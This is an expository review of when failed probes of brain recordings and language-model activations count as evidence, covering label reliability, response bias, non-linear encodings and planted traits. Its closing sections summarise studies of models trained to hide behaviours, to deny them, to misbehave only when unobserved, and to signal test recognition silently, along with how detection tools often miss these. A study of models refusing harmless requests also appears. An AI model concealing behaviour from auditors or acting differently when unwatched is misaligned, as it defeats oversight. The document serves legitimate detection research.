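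The researcher should calculate the smallest detectable effect from the number of models, not the number of prompts. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did the equivalent when they probed an agent's activations early in a run for signs that it would fail. They checked the pipeline with a feature that encoded the outcome, and with random noise and shuffled labels. They then compared only runs of the same task, which gave the AUROC a standard deviation of 0.0193 under chance. For 80% power, the true AUROC would have had to be at least 0.5 + 2.80 × 0.0193, or 0.554. They therefore treat their non-significant results as a sign that any early signal is weak, without concluding that there is none.

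## Are the trait labels sound?

Korjus and colleagues knew which recordings were made with eyes closed because they had told the participants when to close them. The extraversion labels were less certain because they were estimated from a questionnaire. If those estimates were poor, the classifier could fail even if the recordings contained clear information about extraversion.

### How noisy scores hide a real link

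The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variation that reflects real differences instead of noise. Researchers often estimate it by testing the same people twice. Noise spreads the scores out without relating them more closely to anything else, so it weakens every correlation:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the features)

Suppose extraversion has a true correlation of 0.3 with an EEG pattern, and the reliabilities are 0.6 for the questionnaire and 0.7 for the pattern. The observed correlation would be 0.3 × √0.42, or about 0.19. With the Tartu team's sample and threshold, that reduces the power from 83% to about 40%. Even a perfect correlation would be observed as only 0.65. The brain-imaging study *A task-general connectivity model reveals variation in convergence of cortical inputs* uses the same formula to calculate its "noise ceiling",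 the highest correlation that a correct model could reach with noisy data.

Noise in trait scores can reduce decoding accuracy more than the formula suggests. In *How measurement noise limits the accuracy of brain-behaviour predictions*, Gell, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024) added random noise to scores with a reliability of about 0.9. Using functional MRI recordings of about 550 people, they could explain 23% of the variation in overall cognitive ability with the original scores, but only 12% once reliability had fallen to 0.6. Under the formula, explained variation falls in proportion to reliability, so the loss should have been about a third. The rest of the loss probably occurred because noisy scores also make it harder to learn the right weights.

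Results also depend more on chance when scores are noisy. At a reliability of 0.46, the explained variation in grip strength ranged from −1% to 12% across 100 noisy versions of the same scores. Two researchers with identical recordings and equally noisy scores could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

Reliabilities near 0.6 are common. Gell and colleagues found a median of 0.63 for 36 measures in the Human Connectome Project and 0.54 for 17 measures in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. In the Connectome data, models explained less than 2% of the variation in every measure with a reliability below 0.6. Making up for noisy labels takes many more participants. A model trained on 652 people predicted age about as well with labels of reliability 0.81 as one trained on 4,450 people with labels of reliability 0.49. Gell and colleagues warn that without retest data, nobody can tell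 whether a poor prediction reflects measurement error or a weak link between the data and the trait.

The Tartu questionnaire was probably more reliable than most of these measures because it had 240 items, and averaging over many items removes much of the noise. But a reliable score can still be the wrong one to decode. In *The functional neurobiology of dispositions towards negative emotions*, a functional MRI study, none of twelve models predicted neuroticism, and the best had a correlation of 0.00. The researchers then tried 252 models, which added narrower facets of neuroticism, ratings by other people and a second algorithm. The best of these predicted vulnerability to stress with a correlation of 0.21, and of 0.19 in about 100 held-out people. Because the algorithm had changed too, the new labels may not explain all of the improvement. Still, a broad trait score could hide a facet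 that can be decoded.

### What a language model's questionnaire score contains

A language model set to always choose its most probable answer will repeat itself almost perfectly, so its scores can look extremely reliable. But that consistency may come from something other than the trait being measured. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) attributes most of the differences between models' answers to response bias, a tendency to favour one end of the scale regardless of the item's content.

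They separate bias from trait by using items that point in opposite directions. Agreeing with "I worry about things" counts towards neuroticism (a forward-keyed item), while agreeing with "I keep my cool" counts against it (a reverse-keyed item). If F and R are a respondent's average answers to forward- and reverse-keyed items, and m is the midpoint of the scale, then

trait = m + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − m

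On a scale from 1 to 5, a neurotic respondent might average 4 on the forward-keyed items and 2 on the reverse-keyed ones, which gives a trait score of 4 and a bias of 0. A respondent who tends to choose high numbers might average 4 on both, which gives a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1.

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 instruction-tuned models (46 open, 10 proprietary) and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. F and R should be negatively correlated if traits cause most of the differences between respondents, and positively correlated if bias does. The correlation was between −0.69 and −0.82 for people and between 0.61 and 0.81 for models. If ρ is this correlation, bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variation that trait and bias produce together, which is 9–16% in people and 81–90% in models. Five models gave the same number for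 every item, but the models' correlations were still at least 0.55 without them.

The researchers then added 24 instruments for measuring attitudes to risk, including gambling tasks, for a total of 29. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers to different items correlated at 0.61 on average, which a psychologist would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, the average was about zero. Across all 29, consistency fell as the share of reverse-keyed items rose, and this relationship was much stronger in models (r = −0.95) than in people (r = −0.41). The pattern held under ten ways of presenting the items and in smaller and larger models. Proprietary models had about half as much bias as open ones, but still more than the average person.

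Labels from a mostly forward-keyed questionnaire may therefore reflect a model's preference for high numbers. If so, a probe's failure to decode them is evidence about that preference, not about extraversion.

Bias affects balanced questionnaires less than one might expect from the 81–90% figure, because most of it cancels when the researcher combines the items. The neuroticism scale had 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items, so a bias of one point per item would shift the average score by a tenth of a point. But the models score near the midpoint of every trait, so even unbiased labels would barely vary.

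Meyer and colleagues do not conclude that models lack dispositions. Their study covered two domains and treated each model as a single respondent in its default state. Items such as "I like to go to parties" may also not suit a language model.

### Evidence that models have measurable traits

Wulff also co-wrote one of the strongest studies on the other side, *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026), in which 10 open models rated more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting or how moral each word is. Kriegmair and Wulff split the variation in the 74.9 million ratings into what all the models agreed on, each model's general bias, random noise, and each model's particular reactions to particular words. These reactions accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average, compared with less than 0.04% expected by chance. A model's reactions on one scale were also easier to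 predict from its own reactions on the other scales than from other models' reactions.

So models differ in stable ways that bias cannot explain. But these differences consist of many small reactions rather than a single position on a scale like extraversion, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences predict behaviour.

A more direct attempt to measure traits avoids questionnaires and reads them from activations. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, call their method Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation (PVNI). They prompt a model to express a trait, to avoid it, and to respond neutrally, and average the activations for each condition. A second language model rates the trait-expressing and trait-avoiding answers from 0 to 100. If p is the vector from the "avoid" average to the "express" average, and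 n is the vector from the "avoid" average to the neutral one, then

c = (n · p)/(p · p)

score = s₋ + c(s₊ − s₋)

Here s₋ and s₊ are the average ratings of the trait-avoiding and trait-expressing answers. If these are 10 and 90, and the neutral activations lie 40% of the way along p, the model scores 42.

Ma and colleagues compared PVNI with two questionnaires and with ratings of free-form answers, using ten sets of reworded questions for each. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across the ten sets for two traits in two of their three models.

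| Trait and model | 50-item questionnaire | 120-item questionnaire | Rated free-form answers | PVNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion, Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.5 ± 10.5 | 66.7 ± 12.8 | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 42.9 ± 2.5 |
| Extraversion, Llama-3-8B | 57.5 ± 9.8 | 74.0 ± 7.1 | 39.3 ± 4.4 | 51.0 ± 1.3 |
| Neuroticism, Qwen-2.5-7B | 45.0 ± 18.1 | 38.5 ± 9.0 | 28.8 ± 2.9 | 36.5 ± 0.8 |
| Neuroticism, Llama-3-8B | 42.5 ± 10.4 | 30.6 ± 8.9 | 12.1 ± 3.1 | 32.1 ± 1.1 |

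PVNI was the most stable method for every trait and model, although its advantage over rated answers was negligible for agreeableness in Qwen (0.68 against 0.69). Stability alone is weak evidence that the scores are correct, since a method that always returned 50 would be perfectly stable. PVNI does separate the two models on extraversion, by more than three times the larger standard deviation. But it ranks Llama as more extraverted, while the free-form answers, which are the closest thing to behaviour in this comparison, rank Qwen higher. Ma and colleagues claim only to have reduced the variation between prompts, not to have found each model's correct level.

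PVNI scores would also be awkward labels for a probe. They are computed from the model's activations, so a probe could succeed by reproducing that computation.

### Do questionnaire scores predict behaviour?

If models have traits, a good questionnaire should predict how they act. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about habits known to differ between language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Twenty-five models answered each item 30 times. Their answers formed five factors with an internal consistency of at least 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But when 151 people rated the models' replies to ordinary requests, the ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at only 0.09 on average.

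Noise in the ratings can't explain such a low figure. Their reliability was between 0.31 and 0.62, which by the attenuation formula still allows correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. The clearest failure was guardedness, or caution, which people rated most reliably. Its correlation with the questionnaire was −0.14, or −0.18 after correcting for noise. Verbosity was the exception, with a correlation of 0.40 that rose to 0.71 after correction, although with only 25 models the uncorrected figure could be due to chance.

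The human ratings correlated at 0.51 with those of language model judges, so the models did differ in ways that observers could see. This suggests that rated behaviour is a better source of trait labels than the models' self-reports.

Questionnaires predict behaviour better when they ask about the specific behaviour being tested. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes before tasks such as a gambling card game. They varied each model's settings and correlated its answers with its behaviour across the runs. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation averaged 0.40 over three tasks, about as high as in people, while Big Five scores predicted almost nothing. A fourth task, on implicit bias, gave a negative correlation. When the questions and the task were in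 separate conversations, only two of the 11 models still showed a positive correlation overall. For sycophancy, the correlation fell from 0.47 to −0.07, which suggests that the models had been following their earlier answers.

Other tests also give little support to self-reports. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that self-reports predicted the behaviour of 25 models poorly, even in scenarios based on the questionnaire statements. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. These predictions were no more accurate than the models' answers about AI agents in general.

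A poor label, such as a model's rating of its own state, can make a working probe look like a failure. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, trained linear probes for four passing states, such as happiness and boredom, in eight models. Steering along the probes' directions changed the models' replies in the expected way, so the probes had found something real. The researchers also asked the models to rate their own states from 0 to 9. Even in the cases where probe readings and ratings had a clear positive link, readings taken before the question explained only 2.0% of the variation in the ratings. Readings taken after the question explained 13.6%, because the question itself had changed the activations.

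### Labels that come from the wording of a prompt

Methods such as PVNI replace questionnaire scores with contrasting prompts, so the choice of prompts can introduce error. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied this problem for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that a prompt is a test. The usual method takes a model's average activations on prompts that announce a test and subtracts its average activations on prompts that describe ordinary use. The difference gives a direction, and the model's score is how well that direction separates new test prompts from real requests.

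A prompt can announce a test in many ways. Noël wrote six announcements and six descriptions of ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs, and used each pair with the same tasks. Across four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, which model was tested accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the score. The correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to 0.94, depending on the pair. Changing only the description of ordinary use could move the correlation from 0.94 to −0.82. A trend across four models is normally weak evidence, but these trends largely recurred when Noël recalculated them on separate halves of the scoring prompts.

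The main problem was that different pairs ranked the models differently, so adding scoring prompts would barely help. A comparison based on one pair had a reliability of 0.018. Noël estimates that unlimited scoring prompts would raise this only to 0.021, while unlimited pairs would raise it to 0.541. In two other model families, wording also mattered far more than the model did, although reliability ranged from 0.012 to 0.263 across the three families.

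The 0.8% doesn't apply to personality, because evaluation awareness is a different property and the method subtracts averages instead of training a classifier on labelled behaviour. Noël also makes no claim about whether models represent being tested. The dependence on wording may still apply, because persona vectors and PVNI also subtract averages for contrasting prompts. A prompt for extraversion could describe a lively party guest or a confident salesperson, and the two resulting directions might rank the same models differently.

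PVNI's results are mildly reassuring. When Ma and colleagues reworded the instructions to express or avoid a trait, the standard deviation of the scores was at most 1.6 points in Qwen and Llama. But their rewordings kept the same meaning, whereas Noël's prompts described different situations. Three models are also too few to test a ranking. A researcher comparing models on a trait could follow Noël's design and report the score for every pair of prompts. A dependable comparison needs nine or ten pairs, by Noël's more favourable estimates.

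### What a control with perfect labels leaves untested

A control such as eye state or the language of a text tests only part of the attenuation formula. If a probe can decode the control, the features are reliable enough for that target. The control doesn't test how reliable the trait score is, or whether the score measures the trait at all.

Researchers can imitate random errors in the trait labels by flipping some of the control's labels at random. After a median split, a score with a reliability of 0.6 puts about 22% of people in the wrong half. Suppose the Tartu team had flipped 22% of the eye-state labels. A classifier that still learned to identify eye state 85.8% of the time would have agreed with about 70% of the altered labels, far more than chance. So this test, too, is informative only if the control is about as hard to decode as the trait.

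If the reliabilities are known, the formula also shows how large a true correlation a null result excludes. With reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the Tartu study's minimum detectable correlation of about 0.29 corresponds to a true correlation of 0.45, so the study could easily have missed a true link of 0.3 or 0.4.

No such correction exists for a score that measures the wrong thing. A passed control makes it more credible that the activations do not predict the score, but a researcher needs separate evidence, such as ratings of behaviour in other conversations, that the score reflects the trait.

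A positive control can also test the labels if its own labels come from the same source as the trait's. Suppose a probe trained on ratings like those Contreras collected could predict how verbose new models are but not how cautious they are. Unreliable ratings would probably not explain the failure on caution, because people rated caution about twice as reliably as verbosity.

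## Could the trait be present in a form the probe cannot read?

Even if a trait varies in the data and its labels are accurate, a linear probe can miss it because the activations encode it in a form that no weighted sum can extract. A positive control shows only that the probe can read the form in which the control is encoded, and the trait may be encoded differently.

### Two readable features and an unreadable trait

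Suppose a researcher wants a probe to detect when a language model is about to contradict a user. The activations contain two features, each either on (1) or off (0). Feature A is on when the user has called a statement true, and feature B is on when the model represents the statement as true. If the model always gives its own view, it contradicts the user whenever exactly one feature is on, a relation called "exclusive or".

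| A: user calls it true | B: model represents it as true | Model contradicts the user | A + B − 2AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | no | 0 |

If the four combinations of A and B are equally common, linear probes for A and B each score 100%. They look like ideal controls because they use the same texts, activations and code as the trait probe, and the trait depends only on A and B.

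A linear probe for the trait still fails. Any weighted sum w₁A + w₂B gives the "yes" rows the scores w₁ and w₂, and the "no" rows the scores 0 and w₁ + w₂. Both pairs are centred on (w₁ + w₂)/2, so a "yes" text outranks a "no" text exactly as often as the reverse, and the AUROC is 0.5 whatever the weights. Logistic regression, the usual way to train such a probe, sets both weights to zero and is right 50% of the time. A boundary that separated one combination from the other three could reach 75% accuracy, but the AUROC would still be 0.5.

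A linear probe can detect the contradiction if it is also given the product AB as an input. As the last column shows, A + B − 2AB is 1 when the model contradicts the user and 0 when it does not. A small neural network can learn to compute such a term, so a non-linear probe succeeds on the same activations.

The example weakens a null result from one layer more than a null result from every layer. A model that acts on a disagreement between A and B has to combine them somewhere, and it may then represent the disagreement as a separate feature that a linear probe could read at a later layer.

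### Faces that the scanner could not tell apart

The macaque study that Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein cite is a real case in which a control passed and the null result was false. Macaques have several small patches of cortex that respond mainly to faces. *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI* (Dubois, de Berker and Tsao, 2015) compared functional MRI scans of these patches with recordings from individual neurons in them.

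The scans revealed the viewpoint of a face, such as frontal or left profile, in every patch. They did not reveal whose face it was, although neurons in the patches towards the front of the brain encoded identity very strongly. In one patch, AL, the neurons encoded both viewpoint and identity, but the scans picked up only viewpoint.

According to Neuroskeptic, in *Single-Unit Recordings Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA?*, a blogger's summary of the paper, the pictures showed five men from five angles. The researchers recorded neurons in four monkeys and scanned five, but only one monkey had both. (MVPA, multivariate pattern analysis, is another name for decoding from patterns of brain activity.)

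Dubois's doctoral thesis, *Studying Conscious and Unconscious Vision with fMRI* (2013), describes an earlier version of the work in more detail. Two monkeys were scanned while they viewed pictures of four men, each from five angles. Each monkey saw each of the 20 pictures in five blocks, which gave 100 examples per monkey, with 20 for each viewpoint and 25 for each man. The neuron recordings came from three other monkeys and covered 68 neurons in the middle patches, 105 in AL and 159 in AM, the patch furthest forward.

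Dubois used a linear classifier on both neuron recordings and scans. From the scans, the classifier identified viewpoint above chance in all three areas in both monkeys, and its mistakes matched those it made with the neurons. In AL, for instance, it confused left profiles with right profiles in both kinds of data. It identified individuals almost perfectly from the 159 neurons in AM, but not significantly above chance from the scans of AM. From scans of the other areas, it could sometimes distinguish one man, which Dubois attributed to his pictures being brighter than the others.

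Viewpoint was therefore a closely matched control. The viewpoint test used the same scans of the same pictures as the identity test, with equally certain labels and slightly fewer examples per class. Without the neuron recordings, a researcher could reasonably have concluded that these patches do not represent identity.

Dubois tested several explanations for the failure. One monkey's AM gave about as clean a signal as the areas where viewpoint decoding had worked in the other monkey, even though scans are often noisier towards the front of the brain. In AL, identity did not depend on fewer active neurons than viewpoint did. The difference was in how AL's neurons were arranged. Those within a millimetre of each other tended to prefer the same viewpoint but showed no tendency to prefer the same person.

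Functional MRI measures only the combined activity of many thousands of neurons in each small block of tissue. If neighbouring neurons respond most strongly to the same viewpoint, the block's total changes with viewpoint. But if they respond most strongly to different people, every face activates some of them, and the total hardly changes from person to person.

Dubois also tried fMRI adaptation, which tests for a weaker response when a stimulus repeats, and found no consistent sign of identity or viewpoint. Viewpoint served as a positive control because the neurons certainly encoded it. Since the method missed viewpoint, its failure to detect identity was uninformative. Dubois suspected that the experiment had too little power.

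Scalp electrodes combine signals from a much larger area than a one-millimetre block, so the same problem could easily affect EEG studies of personality. It applies less directly to language models, because a researcher can read every activation exactly. But researchers can introduce a similar blur, for example by averaging the activations over all the tokens in an answer. This could cancel a signal that is positive at some tokens and negative at others, while leaving the language of the text easy to decode.

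### Steering a model towards answers that a readout missed

The closest evidence in language models comes from *Steerable but Not Decodable*, in which Nadaf compared two ways of getting an answer from a model. One was to steer the model with a function vector, a direction in the activations that makes it perform a task, such as naming a country's capital. Nadaf computed the vector by subtracting the average activations on prompts without examples from the average on prompts with correct examples. Adding the vector to the activations on a new prompt often made the model answer correctly.

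The other way was to read the answer from the activations with the logit lens. A language model's last step converts its final activations into a score for every next token. The logit lens applies that step to an earlier layer's activations to show which tokens would score highest if the model stopped there. It has no weights of its own to train, so it cannot memorise the answers.

Nadaf tested steering and the lens on 12 tasks in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, for 72 cases in total. Steering counted as successful if it produced the right answer more than 10% of the time, and the lens if, at its best layer, it ranked the right token in its top ten more than 10% of the time. Both methods succeeded in 58 cases and neither did in one. Nadaf had expected to find answers that the lens could read but steering could not produce, but this happened in only three cases. In the other ten,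 steering succeeded and the lens failed. For instance, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B named the right capital 88% of the time when steered, but the lens found it in only 5.6% of examples.

The lens might have failed because earlier layers use a different scale from the final one. Nadaf corrected for this with a "tuned" lens, which rescales and shifts each activation, but it brought only one of the ten cases above the threshold, and only barely (12.8%). Nadaf then trained a small neural network as a probe, along with a control network trained on shuffled answers, and counted the probe as successful only if it beat the control by at least five percentage points. The probe succeeded in five of the ten cases, including the one the tuned lens had recovered. In the clearest case, the instruction-tuned Gemma model was naming the first letter of a word. The lens decoded the letter in 8% of examples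 and the probe in 91%, compared with 35% for the control.

None of the methods Nadaf tried recovered the other five cases, but three of those cases, which involved naming an object's colour, are weak evidence that the answer was hidden. Ten guesses cover most common colours, and the control networks were right 88 to 99% of the time across the six models, leaving the real probe little or no room to beat them by five points. The other two cases were first letters in the base Llama model and synonyms in the instruction-tuned Mistral model.

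The five recovered cases do not prove that the answers had a non-linear form, because Nadaf compared the network with two lenses, not a trained linear probe. No set of linear weights can decode the exclusive-or example, but the logit lens applies only the weights that the model uses for its output. A linear probe trained on the answers might have recovered some of the five cases.

A difference between the two success measures could also exaggerate the gap. For these tasks, a steered answer counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the first three to five generated tokens, but the lens was scored only on the next token. If the model wrote "the" or a quotation mark before its answer, steering could be counted as a success while the lens was counted as a failure.

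For trait research, the study is mainly a warning that a readout can miss something the model can use. Its targets were short factual or linguistic answers, and it does not estimate how often a linear probe would miss a trait. Steering cannot replace a trait probe. If adding a direction makes a model more cautious, this shows that the model can behave cautiously, but its usual level of caution may still be low.

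### When a probe can certify absence

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives a general account of what a failed readout can prove. Let φ(s) be the model's representation of an input s, and let p be a probe that reads it. The probe separates two inputs if it gives them different outputs, and merges them if it gives them the same output. Mahran proves that

if p(φ(s₁)) ≠ p(φ(s₂)), then φ(s₁) ≠ φ(s₂)

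If a probe gives different outputs for two representations, the representations must differ, because the probe's output depends only on the representation it reads. But identical outputs don't show that the representations are identical, because the probe may have discarded the difference between them. A probe can therefore show that a trait is absent only if different representations always produce different outputs.

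A linear probe discards much of the information in the activations. For example, if a probe reduces 4,096 activations to one score, w·a, then any change v with w·v = 0 leaves the score the same, and such changes can occur in 4,095 independent directions. A positive control does not reduce this loss. It can show that a probe separates French from English, but not which other differences the probe misses.

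Despite the theorem, a null result can still be evidence against a trait, for two reasons. First, the theorem concerns one fixed probe, whereas training searches over all possible weights, so a null result after training rules out more than a null result from one direction. Second, the theorem concerns proof, and a well-powered search that finds nothing can make a trait much less probable without proving that it is absent.

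Even a lossless readout would not be enough in practice. In the exclusive-or example, the probes for A and B together distinguish all four combinations, so they lose no information. The researcher would still have to discover that the pattern to look for is exactly one of A and B.

Mahran also shows that another observer helps only if it separates two inputs that all the existing observers merge. After a null result, another linear probe on the same activations will probably add less than a probe of a different layer, a different token or a non-linear pattern.

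### Dispositions that stay silent

Even a lossless probe could show only that a trait was missing from the activations it read. A disposition may exist without appearing in them. A glass on a shelf is fragile even when it is not breaking, and a model may be inclined to answer insults curtly even when nobody has insulted it. That inclination lies in the model's weights, the fixed numbers that training produced, whereas the activations depend on both the weights and the prompt.

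A toy model shows how completely a disposition can disappear. Let t measure how hostile the user's message is, and let one activation be

h = max(0, t − 1)

A later layer multiplies h by a weight v, and the larger the product, the more curt the reply. In an even-tempered model v is 0, and in an irritable model v is 5. On a neutral prompt with t = 0.2, h is 0 in both models, so every activation is identical. No classifier could tell the models apart on such prompts, no matter how flexible it was or how many prompts the researcher collected. On an insult with t = 3, h is 2, so the product is 0 in the even-tempered model and 10 in the irritable one.

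The choice of layer matters even then. The activation h is 2 in both models, because they differ only in what happens to it afterwards. A probe that reads h will detect the insult but not the difference in temperament.

A probe might decode a trait only in situations that bring it out, even though it would decode a control, such as the language of the text, in every situation. Korjus and colleagues raised the same possibility about people, since few situations that bring out a trait arise during quiet rest.

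Nadaf's results include a case that resembles a silent disposition. In some models, including the instruction-tuned Mistral model, no readout could find an object's colour before steering. After steering, the logit lens found the colour in 91.8% of Mistral's examples, up from 1.2%. One explanation is that the model could work out the answer but did not do so until the function vector prompted it. But steering does not always make an answer readable. In the base Llama model, on both capitals and first letters, the lens still found almost nothing after steering.

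Real training changes many weights at once, so a tendency may leave faint traces on neutral prompts too. The toy model shows only that a tendency can exist without leaving such traces.

Researchers can reduce the risk by choosing prompts that are likely to elicit the trait. To study irritability across variants of a model, they could send every variant the same insults and collect activations while it replies. They should also check that the variants respond differently. If the supposedly irritable ones reply as politely as the others, the disposition may not have been active, and a null probe result would be expected whether or not the disposition exists.

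### Why many researchers still prefer linear probes

A more flexible probe can handle the exclusive-or problem, but it can also compute something that the model never computes. Suppose a model never compares its own view with the user's. Features A and B are still in its activations, so a researcher could train a neural network to detect whether they differ, but the network would be making the comparison itself. A linear probe cannot make that comparison, so if it succeeds, the disagreement was already available as a simple direction, and the result is less likely to be a false positive.

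Belinkov describes a long disagreement over how complex a probe should be. Hupkes and colleagues favoured linear probes because a complex one might infer features that the network does not use. Linear probes also tend to have higher selectivity, which is the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real labels and its accuracy on random ones. Pimentel and colleagues argued that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information is present. They later recommended reporting accuracy for a range of probes from simple to complex. Voita and Titov measured complexity and accuracy together, using the length of the shortest code that would transmit the labels to somebody who already has the activations. The code is longer when the probe needs a complicated rule or makes many mistakes.

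Flexible probes also need more data. With 4,096 activations, the useful product could come from any of about 8.4 million pairs. Nadaf's network had 1,024 hidden units, which for a Llama model means 4.2 million weights before the output layer. With a few hundred labelled texts, such a probe can easily miss a trait that is present, so a null result may reflect too little data rather than a form the probe cannot read.

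A positive control can test whether a probe detects non-linear patterns. The researcher could collect equal numbers of texts that are French and formal, only French, only formal, and neither, then train the probe to identify those with exactly one of the two properties. If a non-linear probe passes this test with the same number of texts as the trait probe, it can detect at least one exclusive-or pattern in these activations. A linear probe may also pass if the model represents the combination directly, in which case the control does not test non-linear sensitivity.

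No set of such controls could cover every form. Suppose the label depends on whether an odd number of ten features are on. Knowing any nine of them does not help predict the label, and a sample of 400 texts would miss most of the 1,024 combinations. A trait seems unlikely to take such an awkward form, but a control cannot rule it out.

Many users of linear probes therefore settle for a narrower claim. In an early version, from a 2017 paper that Belinkov quotes, Adi and colleagues proposed that a property is not encoded if no classifier can predict it, then qualified this to "not encoded in a useful way". Braun is more exact in *Excess Separability*, writing that a negative result shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen extraction point, meaning the layer and token the activations were taken from.

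For a trait, a claim of this kind could read: "On these 400 prompts, at the last token before the reply, no linear probe in any layer predicted rated caution with an AUROC above 0.60." The 0.60 should come from a confidence interval or a power calculation, not from the highest score the researcher observed. A passed control supports such a claim well because it tests the same kind of probe at the same place. The claim is also useful in itself, since an engineer, for example, can infer from it that a linear probe at that token would make a poor monitor for caution.

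Braun followed this practice with models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. These models were certainly contaminated, but the contamination might not have left a readable trace. An earlier linear probe by Liu and colleagues had reached AUROCs of only 0.540 and 0.519 on contaminated models of this kind. One of Braun's own tests was at first significant (p = 0.0075), but its p-value rose to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for the uncertainty in a correction that the method relied on. Braun detected no trace in any of the contaminated models, but left open whether language models have an internal signal of familiarity.

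## What would settle it: planted traits and injected signals

All the positive controls so far use a substitute for the trait, such as eye state, language or truth. With a language model, a researcher can train the trait itself into the model. This was not possible in the Tartu study, because researchers cannot make a volunteer more extraverted at will.

### Planting a trait at several strengths

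Suppose a probe has failed to tell the cautious variants of a base model from the others. To find out whether it could have succeeded, the researcher trains new variants to be cautious, some slightly and some strongly. Comparison variants get the same amount of training on the same topics, without the extra caution. The researcher confirms that the variants behave differently, runs the frozen pipeline on them, holding out whole variants for testing, and reports the weakest level of caution it detects. The original null result is evidence only against differences at least that large.

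Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, describe a cheap way to vary the strength. ("Model organism" is the usual name for a model with a planted behaviour.) They average the weights of the trained model and the base model:

W = (1 − q)W(base) + qW(trained)

At q = 1 this gives the trained model, and at q = 0 the base model. But q does not measure the trait's strength. One of their models had a planted bias towards aggressive treatment for young patients, which affected 72% of relevant answers at q = 1 and slightly more at q = 0.8. The bias fell below their minimum only at q = 0.6 and lower. The researcher should therefore report strength as a rate or rating of behaviour.

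A trait is harder to confirm from behaviour when it rarely shows. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five models to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their answers. Without that prompt, ten kinds of attack elicited the behaviour no more often than in comparison models. The researchers then trained both groups on blatant examples of the behaviour, updating only 5% of the weights, and the models that already had it began to show it more readily than the comparison models. A test like this could confirm a planted disposition even when the researcher doesn't know what triggers it.

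### What detection tools find in models with planted behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known collection of such models. It contains 56 variants of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. Some variants learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents about it. They were all then trained not to confess it. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

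With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best of the 13 tool configurations, in which another model wrote many pieces of text for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered activations helped mainly with models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, where they raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. In models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues later reached 59% on the same models in *Introspection Adapters* (2026), using a small set of added weights that makes a model describe its own behaviour. In their comparison, the best activation-based tool reached 44%.

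These figures measure an investigator and a tool together, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes had the right evidence and misread it. None of the tools was a linear probe trained on a named trait. The figures therefore do not give a probe's detection limit, but they do show that whether a tool finds a behaviour at all can depend on the training method, so a control with one kind of planted trait may not hold for another.

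In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted something more exact by training 720 small models to follow hidden decision rules. Each rule used one to four of ten listed facts to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car. An investigator saw ten decisions and had to predict others. When the models gave no explanation or a false one, tools that measure how strongly each fact affects the decision improved the investigator's accuracy by 3 to 5 points. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. Their output mostly reflected which facts the prompt contained, not which ones the model used, and a trait probe could fail for the same reason.

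The closest thing to a planted-trait test of linear probes failed. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a prompt as a test, without mentioning this recognition in its written reasoning. Whether the sign appeared depended on the information the model had about its situation. On one set of exam questions, the sign appeared in 99.7% of answers, but in only 0.1% when the system prompt included a statement that this was not an evaluation.

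Donnelly and colleagues then used ten linear probes to predict the sign from activations collected before it appeared. The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four sets of prompts. On two of the sets it was at chance (0.512 and 0.527). On a third it scored 0.850, but there the first word of the prompt predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973, so the probe may have learned very little about recognition. Another probe's direction had a median AUROC of 0.485, yet adding that direction to the activations made the sign either much more common or much less common.

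If the same probes had found nothing in a new model, that wouldn't have shown that the model didn't recognise tests. But their failure doesn't show that all linear probes would fail. Donnelly and colleagues deliberately built theirs from the base model so that the probes had no access to the meaning of the sign. A probe trained on the retrained model's own answers might have done better.

### Does narrow training make a trait too easy to find?

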